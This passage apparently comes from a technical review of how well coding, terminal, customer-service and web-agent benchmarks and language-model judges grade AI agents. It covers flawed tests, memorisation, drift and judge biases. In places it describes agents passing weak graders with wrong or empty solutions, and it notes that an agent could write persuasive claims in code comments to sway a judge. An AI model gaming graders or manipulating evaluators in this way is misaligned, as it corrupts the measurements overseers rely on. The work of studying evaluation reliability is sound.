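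OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorised content. For at least some tasks, each model reproduced the reference fix or specific wording from the issue. Gemini reproduced one task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another judge to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so the effect on scores remains unknown.

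A narrow test produces differential error when some agents have memorised more of the benchmark than others. Suppose two agents fix the pylint diagrams equally well, but only one remembers the name `get_annotation`. The grader passes that agent and fails the other, so the grader's true-positive rate is higher for the agent that has seen more of the benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly argues that a restrictive test can reward a patch for resembling an undisclosed reference. Screening out narrow tests would remove this advantage, but a model that remembers a whole solution would still have one on sound tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder cases.

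### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers had already found wrong patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) lists two estimates. In a manual analysis of 251 patches by an agent built on GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a much higher figure by strengthening the tests. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote more tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. When they re-graded the top 30 agents, the new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

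A stronger test can also reject correct solutions, particularly if its writer is working from the reference solution. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to how the reference patch behaved. They revised or removed those tests. The 19.8% figure therefore already reflects this correction, but it still depends on the judgement that the remaining tests require only what the issue asks for.

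The two kinds of correction move a leading submission's score in opposite directions. The stronger tests took 16.6 points off the top agent, while the looser tests of Aggarwal and Hu add 6.6 to 12 points to each of the top 30. If both are roughly right, the published score may be more accurate than either correction alone suggests, even though many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong.

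### How much of SWE-Bench Pro is broken

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that require larger code changes than SWE-bench's. Its creators added a list of requirements and the names of new functions to each issue to avoid unfairly failing alternative solutions. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analyses by Claude.

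Weak tests were among the most common faults. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the tests require the wrong behaviour. A developer had mistakenly programmed the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before the correction, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

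OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026, on the 8th according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those tasks:

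- AI agents with access to the code examined each task several times, running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five software engineers looked at each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Both percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator, although 445 went through only the automated filter. Any fault the filter missed is absent from both counts. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

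Agents can still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, but the best had already reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have weak tests, which make them easier to pass. On others, an agent may guess the unstated detail, remember it, or find the solution online.

Scale AI and Reflection AI later repaired the benchmark together. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480 (66%). This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but for 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Excluding those 223 leaves 257 tasks, or 35% of the benchmark.

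| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Who decided | Share of the 731 tasks | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | AI agents, then a researcher | 27.4% | Any serious fault, among 286 pre-selected tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | Five engineers per task | 34.1% | Any serious fault, among the same 286 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two judges that had to agree | 35% | Only tests that demand unstated details |
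| Dan and colleagues | AI agents and engineers | 66% | Any task-specific repair or removal |

The three figures near 30% agree less closely than they appear to, because Aggarwal and Hu's judges looked for one kind of fault and OpenAI's reviewers looked for several. Aggarwal and Hu also had no set of sound SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so they could not measure their judges' false alarms on that benchmark. Dan and colleagues counted 141 tasks (19%) whose main fault was a requirement missing from the instructions.

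False alarms are common when AI agents do the first review. In the last full round of the repair, agents flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

Whenever Dan and colleagues corrected a task's instructions in response to a confirmed flag, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so almost every task is solvable as written. This score is good evidence against false rejection but little evidence about false acceptance, since an agent would also score well on weak tests. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests instead of writing new tests for them.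 In one of these tasks, an agent could pass by supplying a data cache that never stored anything.

### DeepSWE's comparison of graders

Counts of faulty tasks don't give the error rates that the formulas in the previous section require, because one faulty task may affect every run and another almost none. The startup Datacurve tried to measure errors run by run when it launched DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro, in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for about 900 runs per benchmark. A judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong work in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct work in 24%, while the figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

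These percentages look like a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, but they can't be. VentureBeat also gives the share of incorrect verdicts for SWE-Bench Pro as 32%, which is roughly the sum of the two figures. If 8.5% were a share of the failed runs and 24% a share of the successful ones, the overall error rate would lie between them. Both must therefore be shares of all reviewed runs, so the rates in the earlier sense are higher. For illustration, suppose the tests passed half of the runs:

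- 50 − 8.5 = 41.5% of runs were correct and passed, and 24% were correct and failed, so TPR = 41.5/65.5, or 63%.
- The other 34.5% of runs were wrong, and 8.5% were wrong and passed, so FPR = 8.5/34.5, or 25%.

J would then be 0.39, and a true gap of 5 points between two agents would appear as a gap of about 2 points if the tests had the same error rates for both.

The 24% estimate is also less precise than it would be if the 900 runs were independent. A narrow test can reject up to 30 correct patches for the same task, so as few as eight bad tasks could account for all the false rejections. In that extreme case, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

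A language model supplied the labels and no human checked them, so the figures measure how often the test results differ from the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts plausible but wrong patches, the tests will look too strict. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, although it published its data, trajectories and harness. The audits by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues support the finding that SWE-Bench Pro often rejects correct work. The very low error rates for DeepSWE come only from Datacurve's judge, and later checks found faults in DeepSWE.

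In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own tests for less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a plugin that the harness needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Kim did not establish whether the cause was a broken task, an unstable test or drift (a change after release in something a task depends on).

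Datacurve released its revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), in June. It fixes drift in some tasks, removes unstable tests, and grades each patch in a fresh environment that the agent has never touched. Most of the ten configurations run on both versions scored within a few points of their earlier result, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

*Veritas* (2026) reports a tougher test, which deletes one piece of the reference patch and grades the rest. The incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks. This is compatible with Datacurve's figure of 0.3% for wrong work accepted, because the deletion test shows that the grader has a gap, whereas Datacurve's figure depends on how often the agents of May 2026 wrote a wrong patch that such a gap allowed to pass. A future agent that leaves out different things could have wrong patches accepted more often, even if the tests stay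 the same.

The same audit covered 146 tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. On 24 of them, the database comparison passes an agent that does nothing, as in the original airline tasks. On another 33, the grader rejects an agent that does nothing, but it passes one that gets the task slightly wrong.

### Drift and repair in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Before release, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers tried to cheat the graders. Within months, more than 50 fault reports from users were open. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed, in which maintainers repaired 28 tasks (31%) and released the result as version 2.1.

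In 16 of the 28 tasks (57%), the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention. Twelve tasks (43%) depended on software packages, online services or web pages that had changed. Eight (29%) had a faulty environment, often with too little memory or time even for the reference solution. The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had more than one fault.

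A single review cannot rule out later drift, because a task can be sound on the day of the audit and broken a month later. Reading the task files is also a poor way to find drift. When Buchanan and colleagues had several cheaper models label the faults, the labels agreed moderately well on mismatched instructions (kappa 0.60) but poorly on drift (0.21 to 0.41). To detect drift, the team instead reran the reference solution, which fails if something it depends on has broken. They repaired drift by removing the outside dependency or pinning it to one version.

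Their audit used three AI agents. One gathered the task files, earlier trajectories and user reports, a second classified the fault and drafted a repair, and a third challenged that diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The agents could only propose changes, and the maintainers decided which to accept.

The workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers eventually repaired 20, a precision of 57.1%. It missed eight of the 28 tasks they repaired, a recall of 71.4%. Both figures may overstate its accuracy, because the maintainers used the workflow to help decide which tasks to repair.

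A later trial on tasks from a collection called Harbor-Index avoided most of this circularity because the collection's maintainers examined all 34 tasks by hand, including those the workflow had not flagged. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags and found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

When instructions and tests disagree, maintainers can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. The AI company Z.ai had earlier repaired Terminal-Bench by adding the missing detail to the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro. Adding the detail tells the agent part of the solution and can make the task easier. Loosening the tests preserves the difficulty but risks letting wrong work pass. Scores on two repaired versions of the same benchmark may therefore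 not be comparable, even if neither version has faults.

### Failures that computer-use agents did not deserve

Graders for agents that operate websites and desktop programs have similar problems. These graders check a page address, a stored answer or the final state of a machine. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

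The type of fault varied with the grader. On WebArena, five of 23 failures were correct answers that the grader did not recognise. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and five of its 23 failures came from obstacles such as broken search engines or human-verification pages. One OSWorld task was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. The review found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks database records, but a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

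Two judges labelled all 150 runs from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the judges disagreed. The people sometimes disagreed too. On those 104 runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one judge to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The choice of reviewer therefore matters about as much as the sampling error. Without the screenshots, one judge found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14.

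The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. Correcting the wrongly recorded failures would add about 6 points for an agent with a graded success rate of 40%, but only about 1 point for an agent at 90%. These estimates assume that every recorded success is genuine. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't be used to estimate how many points false acceptances would take away.

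### Whether rankings survive repair

Faulty tasks would matter less if they affected all agents equally. Buchanan and colleagues tested this by running 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking changed little. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. When Datacurve revised DeepSWE, the order at the top also stayed the same.

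A rank correlation is easier to interpret as a distance. If no two agents tie, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, or 2.5 per agent, so a typical agent moved by about one and a half places. That hardly matters for separating strong agents from weak ones, but it does matter for choosing between two agents ranked next to each other.

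The high correlation is also partly due to overlap, since 61 of the 89 tasks are the same in both versions. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own scaffold gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents strong enough to solve them. In the terms of the previous section, the old tests had a differential error that put some of the stronger agents at a disadvantage.

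Rankings on SWE-bench Verified were less stable than on Terminal-Bench. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the leading agent dropped to fifth place. Aggarwal and Hu report that all 30 submissions changed rank. The top 30 submissions on a crowded leaderboard have similar scores, so a small difference in how the tests treat them can reorder them. Terminal-Bench's 19 agents had a wide range of scores, some below 40%, which makes a high rank correlation more likely.

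A stable ranking also does not help when the score itself matters. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in deployment and safety decisions, which depend on what a model can do rather than whether it beats another model. Tests that reject correct work can make a model look less capable than it is, and in a safety assessment, underestimating capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### What inspection misses

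An overly narrow test would reject some correct solutions, but agents may never write those solutions. Aggarwal and Hu report four supposedly sound tasks that both judges correctly flagged because the tests required an unstated detail, such as a fixed order for a list or the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions still passed, because agents tend to make the same choice as the original developer. Measuring the effect on scores requires grading actual patches with repaired tests.

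It is also harder to prove that a test is too strict than that it is too weak. One wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong or may be a correct solution that the grader rejected. Someone has to interpret an informally written issue to tell which. Reviewers who have seen the reference solution may misjudge how obvious an unstated detail was, so a solution that an engineer writes without seeing the reference is stronger evidence than another reviewer's opinion.

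Buchanan and colleagues report that two bugs in shared grading code, outside the task files, affected 13 Harbor-Index tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and another mishandled special characters. The workflow also missed a grader that could give different verdicts on the same work. This fault is hard to spot by reading the code but easy to find by grading the same run several times.

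## Language-model judges compared with tests and human labels

Tests reject some correct patches because they check only the details that their writers chose. A judge reads the work itself and could in principle accept any correct solution. Judges can also grade work that no program can check. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on behalf of patients, uses no judge for its scores, so it leaves unscored the 134 of its 210 rules on forbidden conduct that require interpreting the conversation.

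Language-model judges are also cheap. Im had models grade 120 complete customer-service conversations, once with the company's policy and once without it. Both passes together cost $0.64 with a small model and $6.96 with a much stronger one, or about a quarter of a cent and three cents per verdict. Two people labelled the same conversations, disagreed about 62 of them and had to meet to settle the differences.

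To find out how often judges are right, researchers compare their verdicts with reference labels from tests, database states or human experts.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the main choices in setting up a judge. The judge can grade one item at a time (pointwise) or choose the better of two (pairwise), with or without a reference answer. Its instructions contain the grading criteria, often called a rubric. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation.

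Li used pointwise judges. For SWE-bench Verified, Li gave the judges the repository's name, the issue and the agent's patch, but not the tests, the trajectory or the agent's name. Li instructed them to accept a patch if it fixed the problem as the maintainers would expect, would pass the relevant tests and left existing functions working. They returned a short rationale, a verdict and a probability that the patch was correct. For tau-bench, the judges received the policy and the conversation with its tool calls. They were supposed to reject any run in which the agent broke the policy, even if the database ended up in the right state.

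Long trajectories may have to be shortened. Im's main judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and lost the middle of any conversation longer than 12,000 characters. Restoring the full text changed the judge's agreement with human labels by at most two percentage points. Shortening did more damage in a safeguard Im tested, in which a model checks each database change before the agent makes it. This checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, and the checker rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status.

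The harness also needs a rule for replies it cannot read. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that a small general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer unreadable replies rather than the debate.

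### Judging patches without running them

Li had language models grade patches from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared the grades with whether each patch had passed the benchmark's tests. All the submissions used the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and the patches covered the same 250 issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash graded almost all of the 8,750 patches. A fourth judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

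The judges accepted most of the patches that passed the tests, but also many that failed. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini each accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected passing patches most often, at 22%, compared with 13% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for Gemini. These rates varied widely between agents. Gemini accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95% of another's.

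The strongest agents benefited most from this leniency. Li compared failed patches for the same issue, so the result would not be distorted by agents failing different issues. The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from agents with higher test scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A follow-up on eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, gave a correlation of 0.94, although it reused the same 250 issues.

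One explanation is that a strong agent's failures come closer to a solution and so look more convincing. The results contradicted Li's related prediction that judges would accept more failed patches on issues that many other agents had solved. The estimated rate of false acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower for an issue that all the other agents solved than for one that none of them solved.

Faulty tests could produce this pattern. If an issue's tests reject correct fixes, few agents pass them, and a judge that correctly accepts one of those fixes is scored as wrong against the reference label. Aggarwal and Hu's screening suggests that such tests affect more than a fifth of SWE-bench Verified.

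Li checked the labels by having another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the patches using the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and for 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. Adjusting for these disagreements lowered the average false-acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points, and the disputed failures were no more common among stronger agents. This makes it less likely that bad labels explain the link with capability. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person has yet labelled the patches.

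In these comparisons, the judges did not see the agent's final report on its work. Li ran a separate randomised experiment to test whether showing this message would make judges more lenient. For 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, each judge graded the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own message, and the patch with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three changes are compatible with zero, and the intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points for any judge.

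Li cites work by Advani on tau2-bench in which confident closing messages did mislead judges. One reason for the difference may be that Li's judges could always check the message against the whole patch. In a customer-service conversation, the facts that contradict a closing message may be hard to find in a long tool result or missing from the transcript.

### Upgrades that the tests could not confirm

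The three judges put the 35 agents in roughly the right order. Kendall's rank correlation with the test-based order was 0.71 to 0.79, so about 86 to 90% of pairs of agents were in the same order. Many of those pairs are far apart, though, and developers more often need to compare an agent with its predecessor.

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 such pairs of successive versions. Most differed in the model, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and some in the scaffold or its settings. Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 comparisons. In 11 of them, the judge's verdicts led to a different conclusion from the tests:

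- In eight, the judge's 95% interval showed an improvement, but the interval from the tests included zero.
- In three, the judge missed an improvement that the tests had established.

For example, with a different scaffold and settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol scored the new setup 8.0 and 9.6 points higher, and both intervals excluded zero.

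The eight unconfirmed upgrades may still be real. The test score rose in six of them, and 250 issues are too few to confirm a gain of a few points. Averaged over all 60 comparisons, the judges overstated the change from old to new by 2.8 points (interval 1.6 to 4.2), which is better evidence of bias. Most new versions were stronger, so judges that are more lenient towards stronger agents would produce this overstatement.

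The same bias can help a judge detect real upgrades. In Li's simulations, judges that matched the real judges' overall accuracy but treated all agents equally disagreed with the tests' conclusions in about 33% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the real judges. Equal treatment shrinks every measured gap between agents, so more real improvements go unnoticed. Leniency towards the stronger agent offsets some of this shrinkage, but it also leads to overconfidence when there is little or no improvement.

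Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. The correction divides by J, the difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the median J for each judge was between 0.19 and 0.38. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies errors, including sampling noise, but noise explains only part of the increase. For simulated judges that treated all agents alike, the correction increased the error by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The effect also depends heavily on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before the outage, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

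### How one judge reversed a nine-point gap

Li's judges also graded tau-bench conversations by two older agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, the benchmark's grader gives Claude a success rate of 71% and GPT-4o 62%. Three of the four judges ranked the agents in the same order but exaggerated the gap to between 11 and 21 points. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a developer relying on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

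Li traced much of the reversal to one policy rule, that an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke it in every conversation, on average 7.4 times in each successful retail one. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, usually once or twice in each. The benchmark's grader checks the final database, so it does not catch these violations, but the judges' instructions required them to enforce the policy.

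GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%) across the airline and retail tasks, and cited this rule in 31.7% of its explanations. It rejected 68% of GPT-4o's successes, and none of its 236 explanations cited the rule. If it had passed the roughly 111 Claude conversations in which it cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, below the 68% for GPT-4o. The rule is therefore enough to account for the difference, provided the judge had no other reason to reject those conversations.

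A company that cares about every rule in its policy might agree with some of these rejections. The judge failed as a substitute for the benchmark's grader, but the two used different definitions of success. Li concludes that developers must choose the definition before calibrating a judge. Even so, GPT-6 Sol's verdicts are hard to defend as a measure of overall quality, because it also rejected two-thirds of GPT-4o's successes without citing this rule.

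### Four graders on 2,160 conversations

Im compared four automatic graders on the same tau2-bench runs: the benchmark's own grader, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, the same judge with the policy added, and a simple rule. The rule passes a run if the task's reference solution and the agent's run both include a database write, or if neither does.

The judge without the policy was very consistent (98.2%) yet agreed little with the benchmark's grader (56.2%) because it passed almost 96% of all runs. It failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark's grader passed, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the grader failed. With so many passes, even a judge that passed the same share of runs at random would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time.

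The judge agreed with the benchmark's grader 56.2% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is only 0.07. Youden's J is 0.06. If the judge's error rates were the same for two agents, a true gap of 10 points between them would therefore appear as a gap of 0.6 points.

Im also compared all the graders with human labels for 120 runs. The table shows the results when the judges received the complete conversation. The agreement column covers whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last column covers runs in which the labellers found nothing wrong.

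| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own grader | 82% | 0 | 9 |

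The smaller judges passed almost all of the 11 forbidden writes, while the simple rule caught every one. The rule could not have missed any because of how Im defined these cases. A run counted as a forbidden write if the labellers rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a write that the reference solution did not call for, and the rule fails every run with such a write.

The rule did less well on errors it was not built to find. The labellers identified 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them and the benchmark's grader caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs the rule missed, the agent was supposed to write to the database and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Unlike a judge, the rule also requires someone to specify in advance whether each task should lead to a write.

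Eleven cases also leave wide margins of error. If a judge passes 10 of 11, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 59% to almost 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy passed 6, which gives an interval from 23% to 83%. These intervals assume the runs are independent, although some may come from the same task.

Adding the policy barely affected the smaller judges but made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. It caught all 11 forbidden writes but also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Li found a similar result with GPT-6 Sol, which also had the policy and rejected 79% of successful conversations on average. GPT-5 mini, with the same policy and instructions, instead accepted 57% of the failed ones. The effect of a policy document therefore seems to depend on the judge model.

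Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections may reflect a different standard. The two labellers, Im and a colleague, agreed to treat a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent made missteps along the way. A judge that follows the document literally might count those missteps as violations. The labellers often disagreed about compliance, with a kappa of 0.31 even after a meeting to align their criteria. None of the four main graders matched their final compliance labels better than a rule that calls every run compliant. A team independent of Im might also have chosen a different standard.

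Chehbouni and colleagues object more generally to using human labels as a standard, because instructions to labellers are often vague and researchers then give judges different instructions for the same data. Of three papers that validated judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries, only one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, and that paper added an irrelevant term. A judge can match such labels fairly well even when it is unclear what its scores and the labels have in common.

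### Web agents graded by experts

Judges fare better against rule-based graders on web tasks. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had experts label web agents' trajectories, then compared those labels with the verdicts of judges and of each task's own rules. According to Li's summary, the judges overestimated the agents' success and the rules underestimated it. Web tasks can often be completed in several ways, and a fixed rule may accept only one.

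*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found errors by both rule-based graders and language-model judges in tests of tool use. Experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks, including tau2-bench, and disagreed with the automatic grader on 92 (18.5%). Rule-based graders compared states too rigidly, accepted only one sequence of actions or relied on wrong answer keys. Language-model judges deviated from their rubrics and gave agents credit for work they had not completed.

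Li reanalysed 1,106 of the AgentRewardBench trajectories, which came from four agents on 300 tasks and were graded by 14 model-based graders and the original rules. Experts judged that the agents' success rates ranged from 17% for Llama 3.3 70B to 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two experts labelled 84 of the trajectories and agreed on 89% of them, so even a very good judge would not match the labels perfectly.

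As on SWE-bench, the strongest agent, Claude, produced the most convincing failures. All 15 graders accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. They accepted Llama's less often, by almost 7 points. Four agents are too few to establish a trend. Unlike on SWE-bench, judges accepted more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. Li therefore found no general rule about which tasks produce convincing failures.

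Each of the 15 graders compared six pairs of agents, and 29 of the 90 conclusions disagreed with the experts' labels. In 27 of these, the grader missed a real difference, and in the other two it found one that the experts' labels did not establish. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the judges more often reported unconfirmed improvements. No grader reversed a real difference with statistical significance, though the rule-based grader did put Qwen and GPT-4o in the wrong order despite a gap of nine points.

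### Position, length and labels

A judge may also respond to features unrelated to quality. Most evidence on this comes from pairwise comparisons of short answers rather than agents' trajectories.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of comparisons, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues describe the difference of 34 to 41 points as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

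Chance agreement alone can't explain such a large difference between raw agreement and kappa. If chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one third, as the paper estimates, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78, but the reported kappa is 0.48. The rest of the difference probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The average difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 24 points on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, and 10 on RewardBench. A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

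Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it is shown first or second. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, yet it repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly reliable and split its choices about 62 to 38. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the bias was below half a percentage point.

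A judge can change its verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped and still show no overall preference for either position, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Yang and colleagues counted these changes on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7%. Li's and Im's judges saw one run at a time, so order cannot have caused their errors.

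The studies disagree about verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding changes only an answer's length, whereas answers that naturally differ in length also differ in other ways that could hide an effect. Norman and colleagues also used a single rubric and switched off the models' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

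Zhao and colleagues studied misleading labels on code by giving judges a good and a bad solution and adding a note to the prompt, without changing the code. They told judges, for example, that 90% of developers had preferred the style of one solution, that it was a refined version, or that the judge's own model family had written it. Several of the twelve cues shifted verdicts towards the favoured solution, which raised accuracy if that solution was the good one and lowered it otherwise. In the largest shift for a GPT-based judge, a distracting cue reduced accuracy on choosing between software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. An evaluator can leave such notes out of the prompt, but an agent might write similar claims in its code comments or final message.

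Self-preference, a bias towards a judge's own model family, could favour one company's agents even if the judge isn't told which model produced the work. Li's evidence is mixed. On AgentRewardBench, a Claude judge's rate of accepting failed attempts was 5.7 points higher for Claude than for other agents on the same tasks, but a Llama judge's rate was 7.9 points lower for Llama. On tau-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Claude and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favoured Claude. There are too few agents to separate self-preference from leniency towards stronger agents or bias against a particular habit.

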